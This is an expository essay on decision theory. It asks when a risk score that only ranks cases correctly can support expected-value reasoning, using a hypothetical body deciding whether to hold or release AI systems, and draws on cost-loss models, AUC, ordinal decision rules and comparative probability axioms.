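# When a confidence score that only ranks correctly can support expected-value reasoning about AI risk

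## What a ranking score says and what expected value needs

A confidence score is a number that a person or program assigns to a case or proposition, and it should rise as the thing in question becomes more likely. Banks score borrowers for the risk of default, and hospitals score patients for the risk of disease. A score can rank every case correctly, with riskier cases always getting higher numbers, and still not be a probability. A credit score of 700 is clearly not a probability, and a score of 0.7 may not be one either, even though it looks like one.

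Expected-value reasoning multiplies probabilities by stakes. Arguments about AI risk often multiply a probability of catastrophe, perhaps a small one, by a very large loss, then compare the result with the burden of a precaution. If the supposed probability is actually a ranking score, it is not obvious what the product means.

### Probability, utility and the threshold

A probability function gives numbers to events under three rules, which *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a philosophical paper on what such numbers measure, sets out at the start. The event that covers every possibility gets 1. No event gets less than 0. If two events cannot both happen, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their two numbers. A utility function gives a number to each consequence, for how good or bad it is. The expected value of an action is then a weighted sum,

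EV(action) = Σ p(event) × u(consequence of the action if that event happens),

and the rule is to take the action for which the sum is highest. (Philosophers mostly say "expected utility". Where all the consequences are losses in one fixed unit, the two come to the same thing.)

This rule takes only the probabilities from the evidence. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that an agent who cares only about the average result can discard the observations without loss once it has the probability of each state of the world given those observations. An agent with another aim may need less. If it wants the best result it can count on with, say, 95 percent probability, a well-chosen set of states is enough, without a probability for each.

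In a simple example, a body reviews AI systems before release. Holding a release costs 1 and prevents all the harm. Releasing a harmful system costs 20, and releasing a harmless one costs nothing. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and have long used it to value weather warnings. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, lists its four outcomes: a hit and a false alarm both cost C, the price of the precaution; a miss costs L, the loss; and a correct rejection costs 0.

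Richardson derives the decision rule for users of weather forecasts in *Predictability and economic value*. On occasions when the event has probability q, acting always costs C, while not acting costs L in a fraction q of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of qL. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when qL > C, that is, when q > C/L. This ratio is the threshold probability, and for the review body it is 1/20, or 0.05. Low thresholds also occur in weather decisions. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

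Now suppose that the body has only a score between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities. Call the function that converts a score into the corresponding probability its translation, and let the translation here be squaring, so that a system with score s has a true probability s² of causing the harm. Squaring is strictly increasing between 0 and 1, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. The score therefore ranks every pair of systems correctly, but it still leads the body to the wrong choice over a wide range of scores.

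| Score | True probability | Expected harm if released | Choice if the score passes for a probability | Choice on the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.032 | release | release |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | hold | release |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | hold | release |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.8 | hold | hold |

At a score of 0.2, the body computes 0.2 × 20 = 4, which exceeds the loss of 1 from holding the system, so it holds. The true figure is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, so release is the better choice. The body makes the same mistake at every score between 0.05 and about 0.224, the square root of 0.05.

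### What the scale of a number permits

Measurement theory has terms for what went wrong. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed and still serve their purpose. An ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing transformation, because only the order carries meaning. On the mineral hardness scale, for example, talc is 1 and diamond is 10, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. An interval scale, such as Celsius, allows only a change of unit and a shift of the zero point, so ratios of differences are meaningful but "twice as hot" is not. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, allows only a change of unit, so "twice as heavy" is meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens later classed probability as an "absolute" scale, a ratio scale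 whose unit is fixed by the subject matter and which allows no transformation.

By Stevens's test, a scale that is just as useful after its values are squared is not even an interval scale. The score and its square are equally useful to the review body for ranking systems by risk, but not for deciding which ones to hold.

He also warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal, and an expected value is a kind of mean. A pair of systems with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 has the same average score as a pair with scores of 0.2 each. But the average probability is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second, so the expected loss is 2 from releasing the first pair and 1.6 from releasing the second.

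Expected value requires more than an order of confidence values, but only their ratios matter, not their absolute size. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that multiplying all of an agent's confidence values by the same positive constant, including the value for the certain event, leaves every comparison between actions unchanged. The threshold of 0.05 is itself a ratio, since holding is the better action only if harm is more than one twentieth as likely as a certain event. The paper notes a partial dissent from the philosopher James Joyce, who argues that an interval scale is enough under a slightly rewritten expected-utility rule. This changes little for the review body, because on an interval scale that marks both the impossible and the certain event, an event's probability is the fraction of the way it lies from the impossible to the certain. An ordinal scale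 can also mark both ends, but that fraction has no meaning on it.

### Three meanings of "ranks correctly"

People say that a score "gets the ranking right" when they mean quite different things, and the differences matter for what one may conclude.

In the most demanding sense, a score ranks correctly when it is a strictly increasing function of the true probability, as the review body's score is. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, define a case's true probability as the chance of the event given everything in the description of the case. They split the prediction of probabilities into two steps, getting the order right and then recovering the function that connects order to probability, and a correct ranking completes only the first.

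We can observe whether a single system causes the harm, but not the true probability that it would. With enough cases, we can also observe what fraction of systems near a given score turned out harmful, and whether that fraction rises with the score. This condition is somewhat looser than ranking every system by its true probability, since systems of unequal risk can share a score.

Most reports of a score's quality give a measure of discrimination instead of either of these. Discrimination is how well the score separates cases where the event happened from cases where it did not. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what coin-flipping would give. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the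 curve is the ROC curve. It plots the share of events that score above a cutoff against the share of non-events that do, as the cutoff moves.

A good AUC does not guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose the body has records of 100 systems at each of four score levels, and that 0, 10, 2 and 60 of them proved harmful, from the lowest level to the highest. The AUC is about 0.86, and Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, propose calling an AUC from 0.85 to 0.95 "strong". Yet levels 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, and they lie on opposite sides of the threshold, because one system in ten is harmful at level 2 and one in fifty at level 3. The best policy is to hold levels 2 and 4 and release levels 1 and 3, which no single cutoff on the score can do.

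Gneiting and Vogel prove that the frequency of the event never falls as the score rises if and only if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never bends upward, so one would have to check the curve for concavity. They add that curves drawn from real data typically fail this test. Some of those failures must be noise from small samples, but one cannot tell which from a summary number such as AUC.

A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a good AUC. If half of all systems have a true probability of 0.04 and the other half 0.06, a score that tells the halves apart ranks perfectly, but its AUC is only about 0.55, which counts as "weak" in the same vocabulary. The score would still be very useful to this body, because the threshold falls between the two groups.

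The translation also leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on which member of each pair has the higher score, and a strictly increasing function preserves those comparisons. The review body's score, its square and its square root therefore have the same AUC. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting proxy measurements, notes that stretching or squeezing the scores afterwards therefore cannot repair a poor ranking. Even a perfect AUC is no evidence that the scores are probabilities, which expected-value calculations need. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the extreme example of a model that scores every negative case just under 0.5 and every positive case just over it. The model's AUC is 1, but if the review body took its scores for probabilities, it would find all of them far above 0.05 and hold every system, including the harmless ones.

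Two measures of skill can give very different scores to the same weather forecasts. For the European weather centre's forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead, an event with a frequency of about 2 percent, Richardson reports a skill of 0.65 on a measure built from the ROC curve and 0.06 on one built from the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. Richardson explains that the ROC figure is close to the most that any user could gain from the forecasts, while the Brier figure averages over users with every ratio of cost to loss, most of whom have no use for a warning of such a rare event. Even the users who gain most must act at the cutoff that suits their own costs, and an arbitrary cutoff can lose much of the benefit.

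*Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) proves that if outcomes are independent, ranking by the true probabilities gives the highest expected AUC. Without independence, a wrong ranking can do better. In the paper's counterexample, a wrong ranking has an expected AUC of 33/48, compared with 31/48 for the true ranking. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that such cases exist for any number of outcomes from four upwards. AI systems that share training methods might well share faults, so the review body would need to defend any assumption of independence.

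In the remaining sense, a person judges which propositions are at least as likely as others, and the ordering "ranks correctly" if some probability function agrees with it throughout, always giving the higher probability to the proposition the person finds more likely. This is a test of coherence and requires no records. Someone can pass it and be badly wrong about the world, and many different probability functions may agree with the same ordering. If a reviewer says only that harm from a certain system is possible but less likely than not, every probability above 0 and below 0.5 fits that judgement, so it doesn't show whether the probability exceeds the threshold of 0.05. Estimates of AI catastrophe can meet this test more easily than the others, because they are mostly judgements about a single future, with no set of past catastrophes to count.

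### The trouble is an unknown translation

A review body could avoid these problems if it knew how to convert its scores into probabilities. Here it would square each score and compare the result with 0.05, or keep the scores and move the cutoff to 0.224. Forecasters routinely make the same kind of correction. When past forecasts of 30 percent have come true 20 percent of the time, they relabel them as 20 percent, and Richardson recommends giving users the relabelled numbers.

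But suppose the body knows only that its score ranks systems correctly. The true probability could then be the square of the score or its square root. Both preserve the order of the systems, so the body cannot tell from the ranking which one is correct. Under the square root, a score of 0.2 means a probability of about 0.45 and an expected harm of nearly 9, so a system that should be released under squaring should be held. A score of 0.04, which looks safe at face value, means a probability of 0.2 and an expected harm of 4. Holding a system needlessly wastes at most 1, the loss from holding it, while a mistaken release can lose up to 19 more than holding would have.

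What can someone conclude about expected value from a score that only ranks correctly? How much more must they know to complete the reasoning, and do estimates of AI catastrophe provide that information?

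## Choices that the ranking alone can settle

Some choices stay the same no matter which strictly increasing function converts the scores into probabilities. For these, someone who knows only that the ranking is correct can choose as well as someone who knows every probability.

### Equal stakes

The simplest case is a bet. Suppose a person can win a prize if event A happens, or the same prize if event B happens, and must pick one. If winning has utility w and not winning has utility v, the bet on A is better than the bet on B by

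(p(A) − p(B)) × (w − v).

Since w is larger than v, the sign of the gap depends only on which event is more likely. Squaring all the scores changes the size of the gap but not its sign. The size of the prize doesn't affect the sign either. The statistician Leonard Savage, who derived expected utility from axioms about preference in 1954, included a postulate that the event a person prefers to bet on should not change with the prize. Fargier and Perny (1999) explain in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* that such bets then reveal which events a person considers more likely.

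The ranking is also enough when the budget is fixed. Suppose the review body can hold exactly k systems, every hold costs the same, and every harmful system causes the same loss L if released. The expected loss the body prevents is L times the sum of the held systems' probabilities of being harmful. If it holds a system with a lower score than one it releases, swapping the two raises that sum, so the best policy is to hold the k systems with the highest scores. The body doesn't need to assume that the systems fail independently, because expected losses add up even when systems share faults.

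Take the four systems with scores of 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a loss of 20 and a budget of two holds. If the true probability is the square of the score, holding the top two prevents an expected loss of 2.6. If it is the square root, holding them prevents about 19.9. They are the right two to hold in both cases, but the ranking is enough only because someone else has already set the budget. The body cannot tell from the ranking whether two is the right number. At a cost of 1 per hold, it should hold only the top system if the probability is the square of the score and all four if it is the square root.

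### Unequal stakes

If the losses differ in size, the ranking alone still settles the choice when the likelier loss is also the larger one, but not when the larger loss is less likely.

Suppose someone can insure against only one of two losses, at the same price. The first is a loss of 10 with probability 0.2, so its expected loss is 2. The second is a loss of 100. If its probability is 0.05, its expected loss is 5 and the person should insure against it. If its probability is 0.01, its expected loss is 1 and the person should insure against the first loss instead. The second loss is less likely in both cases, so a correct ranking of the probabilities can't settle which loss to insure against.

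The choice depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The second loss is ten times as large as the first, so it deserves the insurance when its probability is more than one tenth of the first's. The ratio is 0.25 in one case and 0.05 in the other, but the ranking shows only that it is below 1. Arguments for giving priority to an improbable catastrophe over a more likely but smaller harm have the same form, so they require at least a rough estimate of the ratio.

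### A test for ranked states

There is a general way to find out whether an order settles a choice between two acts. List the possible states of the world so that exactly one of them is true, and rank them from most to least likely:

p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ.

For each state i, dᵢ is the first act's payoff minus the second's, and pᵢ is the state's probability. The first act has the higher expected value if p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ is positive. A ranking of the states by probability settles the choice if this sum has the same sign for every set of probabilities consistent with the ranking.

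Infinitely many probability distributions fit a complete ranking of n states, but only n of them need to be checked. In *Extreme Points of the Credal Sets Generated by Comparative Probabilities*, Miranda and Destercke study the set of distributions that fit a given list of comparisons between single states. This set is a solid with flat faces, and every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. They prove that the nonzero probabilities at each corner are equal. For a complete ranking, the corners are the distributions that divide probability equally among the k most likely states, for each k from 1 to n. With three states, these are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

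It is easy to check that these corners are enough. Give the even spread over the first k states the weight

wₖ = k × (pₖ − pₖ₊₁), with pₙ₊₁ = 0.

The weights add up to 1, and none is negative because the probabilities never increase down the list. For the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The first state then receives 0.2 + 0.2/2 + 0.6/3 = 0.5, and the other two receive 0.3 and 0.2, which match the original probabilities.

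Under an even spread over the first k states, the expected difference between the acts is just the average of the first k differences. Under any other admissible probabilities, it is a weighted average of these running averages:

p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × (d₁ + d₂)/2 + … + wₙ × (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n.

The first act therefore beats the second under all admissible probabilities exactly when every running average is positive. If some are zero and the rest positive, the first act is never worse.

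Suppose the differences are (−1, 2, 20). The running averages are −1, 0.5 and 7, which differ in sign, so the ranking alone cannot settle the choice. The first act is better by 0.5 if the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, but worse by 0.34 if they are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

If the first two differences are swapped, giving (2, −1, 20), the running averages are 2, 0.5 and 7. These are all positive, so the ranking alone settles the choice. The first act's expected value is higher by at least 0.5 for any probabilities that fit the ranking, even though the act does worse in the second state.

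This goes beyond the most basic principle of choice under uncertainty. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that one should reject an act if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. That principle alone would leave (2, −1, 20) undecided. With the order of the states, one can also reject an act if another does better on average under every admissible probability. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, call this rule maximality, one of several decision rules for sets of probabilities.

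The first running average is the difference in the likeliest state. The order alone can never justify an act that does worse in that state, however much better it does in the others. A precaution against an unlikely catastrophe is usually an act of this kind. If the review body thinks a system is more likely safe than harmful, the difference from holding it is −1 if it is safe and 19 if it is harmful, so the running averages are −1 and 9. Raising the loss from 20 to 20 million raises the second average to about 10 million but leaves the first at −1. The order can settle the choice against holding only if the loss is at most twice the cost of the hold, which means a threshold probability of at least one half. If the body instead thinks harm is likelier, the running averages are 19 and 9, and it should hold the system.

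A little more information can settle a choice that the ranking leaves open. Suppose that in the open case, (−1, 2, 20), the first two states are equally likely. The first state then can't have all the probability, and the remaining averages, 0.5 and 7, are both positive, so the first act wins. Miranda and Destercke also handle such ties this way, by putting equally likely states into one block. Comparisons between combinations of states, such as "the first is less likely than the other two together", can rule out more probability assignments.

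Someone who can rank only some of the states has more to check. Each corner now spreads probability evenly over a set of states. The set must include every state ranked above any of its members, and it must not split into two non-overlapping sets that each meet that same condition. Miranda and Destercke give an example with five states, where the first is at least as likely as the third and fourth, and the second and fourth are each at least as likely as the fifth. This partial ranking has seven corners, while a complete ranking of five states has five. The test is the same as before, with one average for each corner.

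### Rules that use order only

The running-average test still uses numerical payoffs. Often people can only rank the outcomes too, and then even known probabilities may not settle a choice. Fargier and Perny compare two acts on two equally likely states. The first yields the best or the worst of four outcomes, and the second yields one of the middle two. Which act has the higher expected utility can change even when the ranking of outcomes does not. With utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the first act has an expected utility of 0.6 and the second 0.5. With utilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the first has 0.4 and the second still has 0.5.

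Researchers in artificial intelligence therefore looked for rules that need no numbers. In *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997) propose what later writers call the likely dominance rule. Under this rule, the user prefers one act to another if the set of states where it does better is more likely than the set where the other does better. The user needs a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of sets of states by likelihood, which is more than a ranking of single states.

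Likely dominance agrees with expected value for bets at equal stakes, but it can go badly wrong at unequal stakes because it ignores how much better one option is than the other. Releasing a system is better than holding it if the system is harmless, and worse if it is harmful. Under likely dominance, the review body would therefore release every system with a risk of harm below one half, whether the loss is 20 or 20 million.

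The rule can also produce a cycle. Take three states, about equally likely, and three acts whose payoffs in those states are

- f = (3, 2, 1)
- g = (1, 3, 2)
- h = (2, 1, 3).

Act g is preferred to f because it does better in the second and third states. Act h is preferred to g because it does better in the first and third, and f is preferred to h because it does better in the first and second. Someone who follows the rule and pays a little for each improvement can pay three times and end up with the act they started with. This is Condorcet's paradox with states in place of voters, since three voters with these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote.

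The cycle appears whenever each pair of states is together more likely than the third. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, likely dominance still ranks g above f, even though the expected payoffs are 2.15 for f, 1.95 for g and 1.9 for h.

Here, knowing the order of the three states by likelihood is enough to identify an act with the highest expected value. The differences between f and g are (2, −1, −1), with running averages of 2, 0.5 and 0. The differences between f and h are (1, 1, −2), with running averages of 1, 1 and 0. None of these averages is negative, so f's expected value is at least as high as that of g or h whenever the first state is at least as likely as the second, and the second at least as likely as the third. Giving up expected value therefore does not make the best use of the order.

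The acts in the cycle can also differ greatly in value. Dubois and colleagues give an example with six states and three acts, where each act beats the next with a probability of 5/9 against 4/9. If the payoffs are taken as utilities, the expected values are about 8.9, 9.4 and −1.1, yet the third act beats the first. They point out that the cycle depends only on which act does better in each state, not on the size of the payoffs.

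### Why another ordinal rule does not help

Fargier and Perny show that there is little room for a better rule that also uses only order. Their main axiom is that a preference between two acts may depend only on which act has the better outcome in each state, and not on the outcomes themselves or on any third act. They also assume that every act is at least as good as itself, that people can compare any two certain outcomes, and that the order of outcomes is the same in every state that matters. Under these assumptions, every rule is a form of likely dominance, and the rules differ only in how they order sets of states by likelihood.

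The next step is to rule out cycles by requiring strict preference to be transitive, so that if f is better than g and g is better than h, then f is better than h. This has a drastic consequence, for which Dubois and colleagues give a short proof. Let A, B and C be three events that exclude one another, with A more likely than B and also more likely than C. Consider three acts that have the same outcome if none of the events happens, and otherwise have these payoffs:

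| Act | If A | If B | If C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first act beats the second because it does better in A and worse only in B. The second beats the third because it does better in A and worse only in C. By transitivity, the first must beat the third. But the first does better than the third in A and worse in both B and C, so under an ordinal rule it can beat the third only if A is more likely than B and C together.

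Ordinary probabilities don't always behave like this. An event with probability 0.4 is more likely than each of two events with probability 0.3, but not more likely than the two combined. When the condition does hold and one state is strictly the most likely, repeating the argument shows that this state must be more likely than all the others combined. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 meet the condition, and Fargier and Perny use them to show how a cycle can disappear. With these probabilities, the acts f, h and g rank in that order, which is the order of their payoffs in the first state.

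According to Fargier and Perny, when choices rest on the ranking alone, exactly one group of states is dominant if strict preference is transitive and there are at least three levels of outcome. An act that does better in every state of this group is preferred, whatever happens in the other states. If two acts each do better in some state of the group, neither is strictly preferred. Voting theorists call this structure an oligarchy. When no state is more likely than another, the group contains every state, and an act can be preferred only if it is at least as good in all of them.

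If one also requires indifference to be transitive and every pair of acts to be comparable, the group shrinks to a single state. The user compares the acts in the most likely state, moves to the next most likely only if they tie, and so on. This makes a precaution against an unlikely catastrophe almost impossible to justify, because it leaves the user worse off in the likelier state without a catastrophe, and the user rejects it before comparing the acts in the catastrophe.

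In a related result, Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, find that these rules lead to possibility theory instead of probability. In possibility theory, an event is as plausible as its most plausible state. Adding states that are no more plausible than that one does not make the event more plausible, whereas it can make the event more probable. Many unlikely routes to the same disaster would therefore count for no more than the likeliest one.

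Savage's omelette problem is a small example of this. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The numbers below show only the order of the outcomes, with 6 the best.

| Act | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6: six-egg omelette | 1: nothing to eat |
| Break it into a cup first | 5: six-egg omelette, cup to wash | 3: five-egg omelette, cup to wash |
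| Throw it away | 2: five-egg omelette, good egg wasted | 4: five-egg omelette |

Likely dominance ranks breaking the egg into the bowl first if the egg is more likely fresh than rotten, and throwing it away first if it is more likely rotten. If the cook thinks the two equally likely, all three acts tie. The rule never ranks using the cup first on its own, although most cooks with serious doubts about an egg would use one. Dubois and colleagues, who proposed the rule, conclude that it is hard to call such advice reasonable.

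They prefer a pessimistic rule that judges an act by its worst outcome but gives less weight to outcomes in implausible states. For a cook who doesn't know whether the egg is fresh, it recommends the cup. To apply the rule, the user must put plausibility and utility on a common scale, which determines when a state is too implausible for its bad outcome to matter. Fargier and Perny show that the order alone does not fix that scale. They return to the two acts, one giving the best outcome in the first state and the worst in the second, the other giving the second-best and third-best. They make the first state fully plausible and the second half as plausible. With utilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule favours the first act by 0.4 to 0.3. With 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it favours the second by 0.7 to 0.6. The preferred act changes again, even though the orders of states and outcomes are the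 same.

### The case for keeping ordinal rules

Defenders of likely dominance can reject the demand for transitivity. *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2005) cites the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who argued forcefully that models with intransitive preferences deserve study. Bouyssou and Pirlot also see a practical advantage in likely dominance, because it needs only comparisons between outcomes and comparisons between events. Fargier and Perny add that the rule may help describe people who have cyclic preferences. That is a reasonable use for the rule, but it gives no reason to follow it when choosing a precaution.

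Bouyssou and Pirlot also build a model that includes both expected utility and likely dominance. It compares two acts by measuring how much better one act's outcome is than the other's in each state, then combining the measurements. In expected utility, the measurement is a difference of utilities, and the combination is a sum weighted by probability. In likely dominance, the measurement records only which outcome is better. The model shows more exactly than the cycles do where likely dominance loses information. Someone who used likely dominance and accepted the cycles would still be treating a loss of 20 million like a loss of 20.

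Other repairs weaken the axioms. Fargier and Perny consider requiring only that strict preferences never form a cycle, a weaker condition than transitivity, but some state then gets an absolute veto. The difficulty remains if the order of outcomes can vary from state to state. It also remains if transitivity applies only to available acts, provided those include every combination of three outcomes over three states that matter. Dubois and Fargier still find, in a later survey, *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, that rules of this family either leave too many acts incomparable, are "too adventurous" because they concentrate on the most plausible states, or use too coarse a scale to tell acts apart.

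The most useful alternative that Fargier and Perny suggest is a qualitative form of stochastic dominance. One act is at least as good as another if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that level. This relation is transitive, and the theorems don't apply to it because the user compares each act with fixed levels of outcome and not only with the other act. It also agrees with expected utility. An act's expected utility is the utility of the worst outcome plus, for each step up to a better one, the gain in utility times the probability of getting at least that far. An act that is at least as likely to reach every level therefore has at least as high an expected utility, whatever the sizes of the gains.

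In the voting example, if the first state is at least as likely as the second, and the second is at least as likely as the third, then f is at least as likely as g or h to pay 3, and at least as likely as either to pay 2 or more. So f ranks first, as it did under the running-average test, but this time only the order of the payoffs has to be right.

Many acts remain incomparable, however. The review body can't rank releasing against holding for any system that might be harmful and might be safe, because releasing it is more likely to result in no loss, while holding it is more likely to keep the loss to 1 or less.

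## When an ordering of propositions fixes their probabilities

The review body could not rank releasing against holding because it knew only that harm was less likely than safety. If it could also make enough comparisons between harm and other events, and between combinations of events, only one probability function would fit the resulting order, and the body could use that function to calculate expected values.

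### De Finetti's axioms

Some orderings fit no probability function. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed five conditions for an ordering to fit one, and Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* sets them out in modern form. A ≿ B means that a person finds A at least as likely as B, and A ≻ B means that they find A more likely.

- The certain event is more likely than the impossible event.
- Every event is at least as likely as the impossible event.
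- If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- For any two events, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- If C excludes both A and B, then A ≿ B exactly when "A or C" ≿ "B or C".

The last condition, quasi-additivity, constrains the ordering most. Suppose a car is behind one of three doors, and someone thinks it is more likely to be behind door a than door b. They must also think it is more likely to be behind "a or c" than "b or c", because including c adds the same probability to both.

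Every probability function produces an order that meets all five conditions. In 1951 de Finetti conjectured the converse, that any order meeting the conditions fits some probability function. This is true for up to four states, but in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that it fails for five.

Their counterexample can be built from five states, a, b, c, d and e, with weights 9, 20, 29, 39 and 60. We first rank all 32 sets of states by total weight. Dividing the weights by their sum, 157, gives probabilities, so this order meets de Finetti's conditions. Near the middle of the order, {a, c, d} weighs 77 and {b, e} weighs 80, with no other set between them. The counterexample swaps these two sets and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

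The new order still meets all five conditions. Transitivity survives because the two sets were neighbours. Quasi-additivity survives because the sets share no state and together contain every state, so there is nothing to add to both or remove from both. But no probability function fits the new order. Three of its comparisons are

- {d} ≻ {a, c}
- {b, c} ≻ {a, d}
- {a, e} ≻ {c, d}.

If each letter now stands for the probability of its state, a function that fits them must satisfy

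- d > a + c
- b + c > a + d
- a + e > c + d.

Adding the left sides gives a + b + c + d + e, and adding the right sides gives 2a + 2c + 2d. Subtracting a + c + d from both sides leaves b + e > a + c + d. But the swap put {a, c, d} above {b, e}, which requires a + c + d > b + e.

No two of these judgements conflict, so a person could hold them all without noticing a problem. The problem appears only when someone adds up four comparisons.

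### Scott's axiom

The logician Dana Scott found a condition in 1964 that excludes every case of this kind. It applies to any two lists of propositions that have the same length, with repeats allowed, and contain equally many true propositions in every state. If each proposition on the first list is at least as likely as its partner on the second, then each must be exactly as likely as its partner.

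A probability function must obey this condition because the probabilities of the propositions on a list add up to the expected number of true ones. The two lists always contain the same number of true propositions, so their totals are equal. If a proposition on the first list is more probable than its counterpart on the second, then in some other pair the proposition on the second list must be more probable.

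In the five-state order, the lists are

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| {d} | {a, c} |
| {b, c} | {a, d} |
| {a, e} | {c, d} |
| {a, c, d} | {b, e} |

Each list contains two true propositions if the state is a, c or d, and one if it is b or e. Yet the person finds every proposition on the first list more likely than its partner, which Scott's axiom forbids. Transitivity and quasi-additivity are cases of the axiom with short lists. For transitivity, the lists are A, B, C and B, C, A.

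For finitely many states, Scott's axiom is also sufficient, together with de Finetti's first, second and fourth conditions, for some probability function to fit the order. Konek explains the proof in terms of gambles. Each comparison A ≿ B corresponds to a gamble that pays 1 if A is true and costs 1 if B is true, with the two amounts cancelling if both are true. A probability function that fits the order must give this gamble an expected value of at least zero, and must do the same for any sum of such gambles multiplied by non-negative numbers. These are the acceptable gambles. Each strict comparison A ≻ B also corresponds to a reverse gamble, which pays 1 if B is true and costs 1 if A is true. The reverse gamble must have a negative expected value, and so must any weighted average of such reverse gambles. These are the unacceptable gambles.

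Suppose that some gamble were both acceptable and unacceptable. Then some weighted combination of comparisons, at least one of them strict, would have payoffs that cancel in every state. Because the payoffs are whole numbers, the weights can be chosen to be whole numbers too. Repeating each comparison as many times as its weight would then give two balanced lists that violate Scott's axiom. So if the axiom holds, the groups of acceptable and unacceptable gambles don't overlap.

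A theorem of geometry then guarantees that a flat surface separates the acceptable gambles from the unacceptable ones. With two states, the gambles are points on a plane and the surface is a line. In general, the surface gives each state a weight, and the weighted sum of payoffs is at least zero for every acceptable gamble and negative for every unacceptable one. No weight is negative, because a free bet on any state is acceptable. The weights have a positive total, because the certain event is more likely than the impossible one. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities that fit the order.

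The proof doesn't require a complete order, so Scott's axiom still guarantees a probability function that respects every comparison when someone ranks only some propositions. The person choosing among three doors might judge only that a is more likely than b, and b than c. Both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) fit these judgments, but "b or c" is as likely as a under the first and more likely under the second. Konek describes a stricter standard, under which the person must also accept any comparison that holds under every probability function that fits their judgments. Here they would have to rank "a or c" above "b or c", but could still decline to compare a with "b or c".

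### Why an order should fit a probability function

The philosopher Thomas Icard has given a practical argument for meeting this standard of coherence. It concerns dominated choices, which do worse than an available alternative in every state.

Suppose someone whose beliefs follow the five-state order holds four tickets, one for each proposition on the second list, and each ticket pays 1 if its proposition is true. They consider each proposition on the first list more likely than its partner on the second, so they would pay a small fee, say 0.01, to exchange each ticket for one on the partner. After four exchanges, they hold tickets for the whole first list. Both sets of tickets pay a total of 2 if the state is a, c or d and 1 if it is b or e, so the person has lost 0.04 whatever happens. Icard proves that an order exposes a person to dominated choices in this systematic way exactly when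 no probability function represents it.

The argument assumes that the value of several tickets is the sum of their separate values, and that the person decides on each exchange separately. Someone who knew about all four exchanges in advance could refuse the last. But they would then not be acting on one of their own comparisons, which is a reason to revise the order. The argument doesn't show which comparison to give up.

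### From some probability function to only one

Scott's theorem guarantees that at least one probability function fits the ordering, but often many do. For example, suppose an ordering treats "catastrophe" as possible but ranks "no catastrophe" above it. The probability of catastrophe could then be anywhere between 0 and one half, even though the ordering is coherent and covers all four propositions that can be formed from the two states.

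Comparing an event with the outcomes of a reference wheel narrows the range for the event's probability without the person having to state a number. If the person thinks a wheel with 100 equal sectors is equally likely to stop on any of them, each sector must have a probability of 0.01. If they also think a catastrophe is more likely than the wheel stopping on one of three named sectors, but less likely than it stopping on one of four, the catastrophe's probability lies between 0.03 and 0.04.

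The review body doesn't need a range that narrow. Its threshold probability is 0.05, so the one judgment it needs to make its choice is whether harm from a system is more likely than a stop on one of five named sectors.

Large stakes make the right comparison harder. If the loss from a catastrophe is 20,000 times the loss from holding, the threshold is 1 in 20,000. Knowing that a catastrophe is less likely than the wheel landing on a given sector doesn't show whether its probability is above that threshold. Three spins have a million possible results, so any 50 of them together have a probability of 1 in 20,000. But probably few people can tell whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than getting one of 50 chosen results, so comparing the two events may be as hard as estimating the probability directly.

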